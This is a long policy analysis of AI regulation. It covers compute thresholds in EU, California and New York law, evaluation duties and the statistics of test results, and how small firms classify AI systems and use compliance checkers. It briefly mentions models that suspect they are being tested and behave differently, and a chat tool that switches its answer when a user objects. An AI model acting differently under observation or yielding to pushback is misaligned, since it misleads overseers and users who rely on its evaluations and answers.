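This uncertainty doesn't change the answer for the ten-person firm. Its estimate of the share of peak speed could be off by a factor of ten, and the firm would still be far below either limit. It would have to run its eight chips day and night for about fourteen weeks to reach the stricter limit, and for about twenty months to reach the other, a third of the original compute. An owner who doesn't know what a FLOP is can still compare these periods with an invoice for three hours.

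Most firms that alter models are probably in a similar position. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the main training run, and the Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach its threshold. A typical small firm is therefore clearly below the threshold, but it may only learn this by doing the calculation or by trusting someone who says it doesn't need to.

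The few firms that pass the one-third mark count as providers, but they need to document only their own changes and the data they used for them. But if the original model has systemic risk, the altered one does too, and the firm also takes on the heavier duties.

### A mistake on Hugging Face

There is little direct evidence on how well people apply these thresholds. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) looked for some on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. They searched more than 4.2 million "cards", the pages on which owners describe what they have uploaded, for public models, datasets and demonstration programs created up to 2 September 2026. Two of the researchers independently read the 2,000 cards that matched their search terms. After they discarded false matches, 1,394 cards that mention the AI Act remained, or about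 one in 3,000 of those searched.

In 1,129 of these, the owner says that the upload complies with the Act or that someone else is responsible for complying. Only nine owners claim that the Act, or part of it, does not apply. One of them reasoned that their model was not general-purpose because the Act's threshold "targets models trained with more than 10²³ FLOPs".

The Act has no such threshold. The owner had mistaken the Commission's rough, non-binding test for a legal definition. The conclusion may still have been right, since exceptions below 10²³ should be rare. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that a model outside the general-purpose class can still bring duties that depend on how people use it.

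The owner may not have been careless, because the EU's own explanations can make the thresholds sound firmer than they are. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a repost of an EU announcement from August 2025, says that general-purpose models "are defined as" those trained with over 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language. The European Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass the one-third test, but the guidelines treat one third only as an indication.

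One mistaken card shows only that the error is possible, not that it is common. One in nine is not an error rate, because owners who correctly worked out that the Act didn't cover them had no reason to write that on a card, and some who got it wrong may also have written nothing. The study also left out private uploads and cards in other languages, and most of the 4.2 million cards probably describe things that no compute threshold would cover. A better test would be to run Diver's experiment on small-firm owners, using the guidelines and several invented models.

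### Is compute still a good stand-in for danger?

Critics of compute thresholds mostly object that they don't reliably track what models can do. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would therefore take 10²³ in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or in less than fourteen months at the fastest. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch the same abilities. *The Closing Window* warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

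Other critics have the opposite concern, that the threshold covers too many models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 figure, but it had not committed to doing so. If the systemic-risk class is meant for the most advanced models, a threshold that so many models pass is too low.

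Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's aim. The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so the Commission treats high-impact capabilities as a changing standard. This argues for a threshold that rises as the leading developers use more compute. The American state laws address "catastrophic risk". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that in New York this includes expert-level help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model that can give such help is no less dangerous when a better one appears, so a threshold aimed at this risk should fall as more efficient training reduces the compute needed to build one. Legislators voting on a new threshold need to know which aim it serves.

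Training compute also leaves out inference, the arithmetic a computer does each time someone uses a model. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at inference. The second model would be below both the American and the European thresholds. The paper found no threshold law that attaches duties to inference.

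*Beyond Training* reports that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways around a threshold: using heavy inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a model that has already been trained. The Commission partly addresses this by counting the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model. For distilled models, it does not count the parent model's training compute, so distillation remains a partial way around the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

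Adding inference to the threshold would improve its fit but could make it much harder to apply. A developer trains a model once and can record how much compute that took. Inference happens whenever a customer uses the model, often on someone else's computers, so nobody knows the total when the model goes on sale. Depending on how lawmakers wrote the rule, the ten-person firm might have to track its tenants' questions to find out whether it was covered.

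The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are only a first filter. With a threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, nearly every small firm can conclude that the heaviest duties do not apply to it, without having to judge whether its product is dangerous. The EU can also correct the filter's mistakes, because providers can contest their classification and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

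This reply works well against the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, but less well against the complaint that it misses dangerous ones. The Commission can add a model below the threshold only if it notices the model first, and developers have no duty to notify it merely because a model came close. The public also bears any harm from a missed model, while firms are the ones who save reading time.

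For now, legislators could improve the fit and keep most of that saving. If they lowered the 10²⁵ threshold a hundredfold, the ten-person firm's fine-tuning would still be about 2,400 times below it. But the estimates in *The Closing Window* imply that the compute needed for an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would fall to what the firm used for fine-tuning in about three years at the fast rate, or about eleven at the slow one. This extrapolation is very uncertain, because the estimates differ twentyfold and the trend may not last. If it did last, no compute threshold could cover models with that ability and still exempt small firms.

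### Revenue and authorship as alternatives

According to Cooley, New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that legislators used compute spending because most AI developers did not yet have significant revenue. The amended Act instead uses California's $500 million revenue test, which narrows the group with the additional duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

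Revenue is much easier to check than compute, because every company needs it for its accounts. The main complication is that the test includes affiliates' revenue. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares its controlling owner, even through intermediaries. A small laboratory in a large group may therefore need figures from its parent company to know whether it meets the test.

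A revenue threshold is a worse fit. A start-up that raises billions of dollars and trains a very capable model while selling almost nothing would escape the heavier duties. The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose revenue jumped from $50 million to $600 million in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. On its own, the threshold would also cover supermarkets and oil companies. It works in California and New York because it applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

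A third kind of trigger depends on who developed the model. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies in New York that only use or host other people's models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. Most small firms can tell immediately whether they developed the model, without knowing anything about compute.

| Trigger | Clarity | Ease of application | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
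| Training compute | High for the number, lower for what counts towards it | Low without the developer's records | Moderate, and probably getting worse |
| Revenue | High, apart from affiliates | High | Poor on its own, because income says little about a model's abilities |
| Having developed the model | High, unless the firm altered someone else's | High for most firms | Good at sparing firms that only use AI, but no guide to danger |

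The order of these tests matters because a firm can stop at the first one that rules it out. A letting agent that only uses a chatbot can stop at the question of who developed the model. A small company that trained its own model would have to go on to the compute test. The revenue test comes last because a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish a transparency report.

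The ten-person firm is one of the awkward cases because it has altered a model. Its case could be more awkward if the open model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's count includes fine-tuning, but the usual one-line summary of the law omits whether a firm that modifies a model must add the original developer's operations to its own. If it must, three hours of fine-tuning could make the ten-person firm a frontier developer. The EU's one-third test is clearer for such a firm, though it requires a calculation.

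## Evaluation duties: what the law asks for and who can check it

A compute threshold determines which developers must evaluate their models, but the laws describe the evaluation much less precisely. The central phrase in the EU's duty is "state of the art".

### The wording in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's *Article 55* requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It is hard for a protocol to be both standardised and state of the art, because many organisations must agree on it before it becomes standard. That can take years, and by then researchers may have found a better one. Until a harmonised standard exists, a provider can either rely on the code of practice or show the Commission that another method is adequate.

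The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with systemic risk, requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Its glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best. A provider that only copies its competitors doesn't meet this standard, but the glossary doesn't specify how far beyond best practice it must go.

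The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its use of outside evaluators. The law doesn't name a test or a level of quality. The developer must follow its own framework, so it writes much of the rule it has to obey. With each new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this a "very light-touch approach".

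When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced it with a text very close to California's, except that the framework "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same subjects. California's law says "approaches" instead of "handles", which probably matters little. Officials could cite "in detail" as a reason to reject a vague framework, although the text doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

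| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing required | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial tests | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Same as California |
| Who receives the detailed results | The Commission | No agency automatically | No agency automatically, but a new state office can require more reporting |
| What the public sees | A summary, where necessary | A summary with each new frontier model | Same as California |
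| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### From the statute to the public summary

Suppose a large developer wants to release a model in both Europe and California, and has to find out how much the model would help someone carry out cyberattacks.

A legislator who reads Article 55 can tell that the developer must test the model, try to make it behave harmfully and keep records. The article doesn't mention cyberattacks or set a pass mark.

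The code supplies some of the missing detail. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model and large-scale manipulation. The developer must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Its testers must also draw out the model's abilities, a process engineers call elicitation, at least as skilfully as a likely attacker would.

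A non-expert can check some of the voluntary code's requirements with a calendar or a list of names. Under the code, 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. The code also requires outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. But a non-expert can't judge how well the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities.

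Even a good paraphrase can leave out part of the duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), an advocacy group's comparison of developers' practices, condenses the rule on outside evaluators into one readable sentence. That sentence includes both exceptions but omits a requirement attached to the second, that a developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

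The developer then writes its own protocol. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a template in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on both the code and SB 53. Under the template's suggested wording, a model poses an unacceptable level of cyber risk if it could carry out attacks on its own with the "sophistication and scale typically associated with nation-state cyber operations", at a cost no higher than that of human experts. Most legislators would understand this and could argue about whether the limit is too high. But testers can't let a model attack a real power grid, so they have to give it practice targets and infer the rest. The wording doesn't show which targets they used or how they drew the inference. METR also warns that it doesn't consider the example state of the art, so a developer that copied it could still fall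 short of the code.

The detailed results go to the Commission in a confidential report. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored each test and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials, but not the public, can use this information to check whether a test measured what the developer claims.

The public may get only a shorter version, or nothing. Under the code, a developer publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken its safeguards. SB 53 is stricter and requires a large developer to publish a summary every time. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows.

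A journalist can check that the summary exists, reports a result and covers the role of outside evaluators. The result may be a single sentence stating that the model did not reach the unacceptable level. An expert would need the practice targets, elicitation methods and samples to dispute that sentence, but the summary does not have to include any of them.

### Why a law can't simply name a test

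Legislators could avoid much of this vagueness by writing a particular test and a pass mark into the law. But a model's score also depends on the test setup, including the instructions and tools the model gets, how long it can work and how many attempts it has.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), quotes results that ARC Prize verified for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. The model scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. A law that imposed duties on any model scoring above 90 per cent would cover GPT-6.2 Astra only if the test used the adapted setup.

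The number of attempts alone can change a score dramatically. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about their setups. One entry mentions "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing on this basis is

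*1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, or 67 per cent.*

Both 20 per cent and 67 per cent are correct. The 67 per cent figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 20 per cent figure to a user who will act on the first answer.

A law could specify the setup too, but tests can lose their value quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50 per cent within eight months, sooner than legislators might have expected if they had written that threshold into a bill in March. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, had different problems. According to Epoch AI's page on the test (September 2026), OpenAI declared in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If a statute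 had named this test, the legislature would have had to amend the law or leave regulators relying on a faulty test.

Models also often suspect that they are being tested, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, so their behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

### What a perfect score proves

Even a well-designed test can mislead readers who don't know how much a given number of trials can prove. Suppose readers see a summary in which a model refused all 100 requests for help with an attack. Many would conclude that it always refuses, or at least fails less than once in 100.

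If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials is

*(1 − p)¹⁰⁰.*

A model that fails on 3 per cent of requests still has about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the perfect score rules out failure rates above about 3 per cent but not lower ones. A model that fails on 1 per cent of requests would get a perfect score more than a third of the time.

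A reader can estimate the highest failure rate consistent with the result by dividing 3 by the number of trials run without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The shortcut gives too favourable an answer if the trials aren't independent. A hundred rewordings of the same request may provide little more evidence than one trial. The result also applies only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for requests that the testers didn't think of.

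The same reasoning applies to the five random samples the Commission receives. If an official checks all five and finds nothing wrong, up to 45 per cent of the outputs in that evaluation could still be faulty, at the same level of confidence. The Commission can ask for more samples, but the official has to realise that five are too few.

### The choices behind "accuracy"

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The ten-person firm will face this duty if it sells the version of its assistant that filters job applications. The phrase contains no technical terms, but *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four difficult choices involved in applying it, using the example of software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

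One such app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent, but that figure may mean little. Suppose 10,000 people use an app and 20 of them have melanoma. A useless program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 9,980 times, or 99.8 per cent, and finds no cancers. A second program finds 18 of the 20 cancers but also sends 100 healthy people to a doctor. It is right 9,898 times, so its accuracy is lower than the useless program's, at about 99 per cent.

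A developer therefore has to choose what to measure. Recall, the share of real cases that a program finds, is 90 per cent for the second program and zero for the first. Precision, the share of a program's warnings that are correct, is only about 15 per cent for the second. The developer must also decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one more cancer. A score that combines the two measures can make that decision hard to see.

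The choice of test data also matters, because a test set can include the right proportions of women and of black patients but too few black women to reveal that the program fails for them. Finally, someone has to set the pass mark, which could be the performance of an average doctor or of the best one. It should probably be higher for a program that replaces a dermatologist than for one that helps a general practitioner.

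The firm would face similar choices with job applications, where a missed case might be a good candidate whom the software rejects. The Act helps by requiring providers to list and justify their measures. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that outside auditors and officials may lack the access and resources to assess the choices properly. They expect the planned European standard to describe procedures and leave the hard choices to providers.

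Even the word "accuracy" has two meanings. Engineers usually use it for the share of predictions that are correct. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission uses it for a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. An engineer and a lawyer could disagree about what the word means without noticing.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that high-risk systems are too varied for uniform pass marks to work. This is convincing for the Act as a whole, because no single number suits both cancer detection and recruitment, but less so for one well-studied use. For example, regulators could set a minimum recall for melanoma apps if they were willing to decide openly how many missed cancers are acceptable.

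### Counting deaths and dollars

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk mostly by its consequences. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escape its developer's or user's control, or commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. New York uses the same definition.

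Any legislator can understand these figures and debate whether 50 should be 500, but no test measures them directly. A developer might find that a model doubles the share of volunteers who complete a difficult laboratory exercise. To connect this result with the legal definition, the developer must estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how often success in the exercise would carry over to real life and how many people would die. If two experts' estimates of the number of attempts differ a hundredfold and they agree on everything else, their estimates of expected deaths will also differ a hundredfold. The law doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material".

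An assessor also needs technical knowledge to apply one of the exceptions. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form, so the assessor has to know what is already in textbooks and on websites.

Harm-based wording works better after something has gone wrong, because investigators can count deaths and estimate damage instead of predicting them. People may still dispute whether the model materially contributed to the harm. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

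### Prescribed tests or open duties with disclosure

Prescribed tests are easier for non-experts to check. An official can go through the steps one by one, and the public can compare developers that ran the same test. The main drawbacks are that developers can train their models for a known test and that the law may keep requiring it after it stops being useful.

Open duties let developers adopt better tests as soon as researchers invent them, but the readers of the results then need much more expertise. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026), which has one co-author from the Commission's AI Office, argues that engineers and lawyers can't easily check each other's work. The engineers who run tests usually have no legal training, and the lawyers who receive the results usually can't tell whether a test answers the legal question. The paper also notes that experts haven't agreed on what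 level of properties such as bias or robustness counts as compliance, and treats premature standardisation as a risk.

How well an open duty works therefore depends on the regulator's ability to understand what it receives. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to conduct its own evaluations and request access to models. But Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible had 36 staff. A year earlier, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Commission's safety chapter had called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100.

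A rough calculation suggests what 36 people can do. The drafters assumed that the duties would apply to between 5 and 15 providers. The code generally requires an updated report on a provider's most capable models every six months, so 15 providers with one such model each would send about 30 reports a year. The unit could probably read them all. But suppose it wanted to repeat the tests for all four risks, with three people spending 20 working days on each. This would take

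*30 reports × 4 risks × 3 people × 20 days = 7,200 working days.*

Thirty-six people together work about 7,900 days a year, so repeating tests would occupy almost the whole unit. The drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. The unit will have to choose which results to check and take the rest largely on trust.

American state agencies have less to read. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disaster response, regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The law requires the office to review reports of critical safety incidents but not these summaries. New York has created a specialised office within its financial regulator and charges large developers for the office's running costs. That seems a better design, because the state can pay for expertise without relying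 on its general budget.

Open duties can also encourage vague frameworks. Since both states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, a developer is safest promising very little. The ban on false or misleading statements helps only partly, because a vague promise is rarely false. New York can address this problem through its requirement for detail and the office's power to make rules.

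Lawmakers could leave the choice of tests open but require public summaries to state certain facts, such as the number of trials and failures, the number of attempts allowed, the main features of the setup and who ran the test. Such a requirement would stay useful longer than one that names a specific test. If no trials failed, any reader could divide 3 by the number of trials to get a rough upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Developers could still inflate the number of trials by running near-identical ones, so an expert would have to check some summaries. At present, neither SB 53 nor the code explicitly requires a public summary to give the number of trials.

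## How firms without lawyers work out which duties apply

Small firms have to work out which parts of the AI Act apply to the products they sell or use, usually without a lawyer. To do this, a firm has to gather the questions it needs to answer from several articles and two annexes.

### The questions in order

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, arranged the questions as a decision tree, and two legal experts checked it. With the 2026 amendments added, the steps are roughly these:

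1. Does the Act reach the system? It does if a firm sells the system in the EU, if the firm using it is based there, or if anyone uses its output there. Purely military systems and systems built only for scientific research are exempt.
2. Is it an "AI system"? The software must have some autonomy and must infer from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content.
3. Does it involve a practice that the Act bans?
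4. Does product-safety law make it high-risk? This happens if the AI is a safety component of a product covered by one of 20 EU laws, or is such a product itself, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.
5. Is its use on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment?
6. If so, does an exception apply?
7. Does it talk to people, generate content, recognise emotions or sort people by their biometric data? If so, it has transparency duties.

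A ban ends the matter. A high-risk system can have transparency duties as well, so its provider still has to answer the last question.

The exceptions are the most complicated part. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if its task is so minor that it poses no significant risk. It might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for an assessment. No exception applies if the system profiles people, which in data protection law means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict how well they would do a job. A provider that relies on an exception must write down its reasons before selling the system, and must register the system.

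Two common products show how the questions work.

| Question | CV-screening tool | Email spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Within the Act's reach? | Yes, if sold or used in the EU | Yes, if sold or used in the EU |
| An AI system? | Yes, if it learned from examples how to rank applicants | Yes, if it learned from examples what spam looks like |
| A banned practice? | No, though inferring applicants' emotions from video could be one | No |
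| High-risk under product-safety law? | No | No |
| A listed high-risk use? | Yes, recruitment | No |
| An exception? | No, because it profiles applicants | Not needed |
| Transparency duties? | Only if it also chats with applicants or writes to them | No |
| Result | High-risk | Minimal risk |

The ten-person firm's assistant could be a CV-screening tool that filters job applications. Ranking applicants by their likely suitability is profiling, so the exception isn't available, even if the owner thinks the tool does only preparatory work because a recruiter makes the final decision. A version that only converted CVs into a standard layout would probably count as performing a narrow procedural task, but the firm's website could describe both versions in the same way.

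The spam filter is easier, but it can still be unclear whether it counts as an AI system. A filter that blocks every message containing certain words follows fixed rules and may not be AI. In February 2025, the Commission published guidelines that exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the guidelines don't define this phrase. The uncertainty hardly matters for a spam filter, because it is either minimal risk or not covered.

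Even if an AI system is "minimal risk", anyone who provides it or uses it at work must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union legislature softened this duty in 2026, partly because it burdened smaller firms, and no longer requires a "sufficient level" of AI literacy.

### What 78 employees found difficult

Schnitzer and colleagues built their decision tree into a website and tested it at a company with more than 100,000 employees. In the first phase, 11 practitioners each classified an AI system from their own work while at least two researchers watched by screen share. The systems included one that controls heating and ventilation in buildings and another that monitors train cameras for fights. In the second phase, 67 employees used the site alone after a short tutorial. The site logged how long they spent on each question and what help they opened.

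Ten of the 11 observed practitioners later answered a questionnaire. Half of those who responded to the question about confidence felt confident classifying a system using only the website. Only a quarter agreed that the wording had made the questions difficult, but that figure is probably too low because the researchers had sometimes explained the wording when asked.

Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about product-safety law. To answer it, a firm must know whether any of the 20 laws covers its product and whether that law requires an outside assessment. Each law has its own definitions and procedures. Schnitzer and colleagues think this takes far more legal and technical knowledge than most practitioners can reasonably be expected to have.

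Users mostly opened the definitions and worked examples. They found links to the text of the Act least useful. Only six of the 67 users pressed the button for an expert's contact details, yet access to an expert received the highest rating of any kind of help. This is probably because the few people who need an expert need one badly.

These results show how confident people felt and how much difficulty they had, but not whether they answered correctly. The researchers saw practitioners misclassify systems but didn't measure how often. Some of the 46 people who reported no difficulty may have misread a question without realising it. Schnitzer and colleagues also warn that unsure users may choose an answer and carry on.

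An earlier study by Hanif and colleagues (2024), which also used a decision tree, came closer to measuring correctness by testing whether people without legal training could classify AI systems accurately. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, it gave early evidence that this was feasible, but it used a draft of the Act. Neither study shows how often non-lawyers reach the right answer under the current Act.

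It is also unclear how well the results apply to small firms. The 11 observed practitioners were mostly engineers, data specialists and managers, and all knew at least a little about the Act. The owner of a ten-person firm may know less. But the owner's system may also be easier to classify, because a small firm may have a single product with one clear use, and practitioners had more trouble classifying systems that were unfinished or had many functions.

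### Safety components and imagined misuse

Practitioners struggled with "safety component" partly because the Act's definition was vague. Other laws, such as the EU's machinery regulation, define the term differently, so an engineer who knows machinery law could apply the wrong definition without noticing.

The practitioners were using the original definition, before the Omnibus excluded convenience and efficiency features. The exclusion doesn't cover features whose failure would endanger health and safety. For example, an AI feature that varies the speed of a lift to save electricity is still a safety component if a fault could injure passengers, but a firm that read only the exclusion would conclude that it isn't. The new definition is probably clearer than the old one, but the study finished collecting data before February 2025, so it can't show whether practitioners find the new definition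 easier.

The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028. A machinery maker could therefore classify its AI correctly but look for its duties in the AI Act instead of machinery law.

Several practitioners also misclassified systems by asking whether someone could misuse them in a way the Act bans. For instance, the developer of the train-camera system might imagine an operator using it to identify passengers and conclude that the Act prohibits it. Schnitzer and colleagues say this happened because the bans describe actions and outcomes, while the high-risk rules describe kinds of system. They think the practitioners should have considered each system's intended use.

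For some bans, firms can no longer safely ignore misuse. The 2026 ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent can apply even if the provider did not intend the system to do so, if the result was foreseeable and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban on manipulative systems also covers some harmful effects that nobody intended. A question such as "Is your system intended to do any of the following?" would therefore mislead a firm about both bans.

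### Online compliance checkers

Many firms will use a free online compliance checker instead of reading the EU AI Act. The user answers questions about an AI system, and the checker lists the duties that may apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of these tools, chosen from an initial 45. One, run by the Future of Life Institute, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

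Eight of the 12 tools are questionnaires. The researchers invented six AI systems, including a CV screener and a spam filter, and entered each into all eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. Because the researchers supplied the facts, the reports show how the tools perform when the answers are careful. A confused owner could get worse results, and none of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

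Tao and colleagues measured how definite the reports were by counting the sentences that contained at least one of 213 hedging expressions, such as "may" or "likely". On average, 65 per cent of the sentences in a report were hedged. The rate in collections of scientific writing is 13 to 23 per cent, although Tao and colleagues note that such texts have a different purpose.

| Checker | Hedged sentences, CV screening | Hedged sentences, spam filter | Average over six systems |
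|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV Risk Navigator | 20% | 43% | 34% |
| Future of Life Institute | 50% | 100% | 59% |
| European Commission | 42% | 100% | 83% |
| Average of all eight | 49% | 73% | 65% |

The Commission's own checker gave the second most hedged answers of the eight. Answers about the spam filter were also more hedged than those about the CV-screening tool, even though a spam filter is the standard example of a harmless system. Perhaps this is because a checker has to rule out every other category before it can give a firm the result that no special duties apply.

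The hedging rate is a crude measure because it doesn't distinguish justified hedges from unjustified ones. If the law is unsettled or a fact is missing, "may" is the right word. A report that never hedged would get a perfect score even if every sentence were wrong. TÜV's tool had the lowest rate, but one of its questions treats any real-time biometric identification as banned. The Act bans it only for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. To continue, a private company with such a system has to answer inaccurately that it uses none of the practices the tool treats as banned.

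Tao and colleagues also measured whether the reports tell people what to do. They took every sentence with a word such as "must", "should" or "need", and calculated the share that gave no practical instruction. "You must ensure human oversight" would be included in that share because it doesn't specify a step, such as naming the person who will review each rejected application. The average share was 84 per cent, and for the Commission's checker it was 100 per cent.

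This result depends heavily on what counts as an instruction. When Tao and colleagues also accepted plain statements of a duty, the average fell from 84 to 33 per cent. So the reports tell firms about many of their duties but seldom explain how to carry them out. Telling firms about their duties may be enough for a tool that offers only a risk level.

The gaps in coverage are harder to excuse. Ten of the 12 tools cover the bans and the high-risk test. Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management and data quality to record-keeping and human oversight, but each is covered by only four or five tools. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covers any of these articles. The ten-person firm could learn from one of these questionnaires that its CV filter is high-risk and still have little idea how much work compliance involves.

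The ten-person firm would also need to know whether it is a provider or a deployer, and whether the question concerns its product or the model inside it. Reports from only four of the eight questionnaires identified the user's role, and only two identified whether the user had a model or a system. The Commission's checker did both, so its heavily hedged reports may still be more useful to this firm than more confident ones that omit this information.

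### Do AI-based tools do better?

A chat assistant lets an owner describe a product in ordinary words and ask what a term means. Tao and colleagues tested one built on ChatGPT and found its answers unstable. Given the same prompt, it wrongly classified a system as banned when running on the model GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, it called a system banned, then correctly changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. An owner who dislikes a correct answer could also object and get a wrong one.

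Those models are now old, and a newer tool called TERE4AI relies less on a language model's judgement. It reads a system's documentation, proposes facts about the system and quotes the passage behind each one. A person can correct these facts before an ordinary program, without a language model, applies fixed rules to decide the risk level. A language model, GPT-6 Astra in the published test, then writes requirements for the system. This approach suits a small firm because its owner can check facts about the product much more easily than a legal conclusion.

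*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tests the tool on two open-source systems. Five AI ethics experts rated 37 of the 250 requirements it produced, all from Articles 9 to 15, where the questionnaires are weakest. A majority rated all 37 correct and complete, 35 clear and 36 specific to the system. One of the systems ranks job applicants, and all five experts agreed with the tool's high-risk classification. The other measures features of the body from medical scans. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it banned and one couldn't tell.

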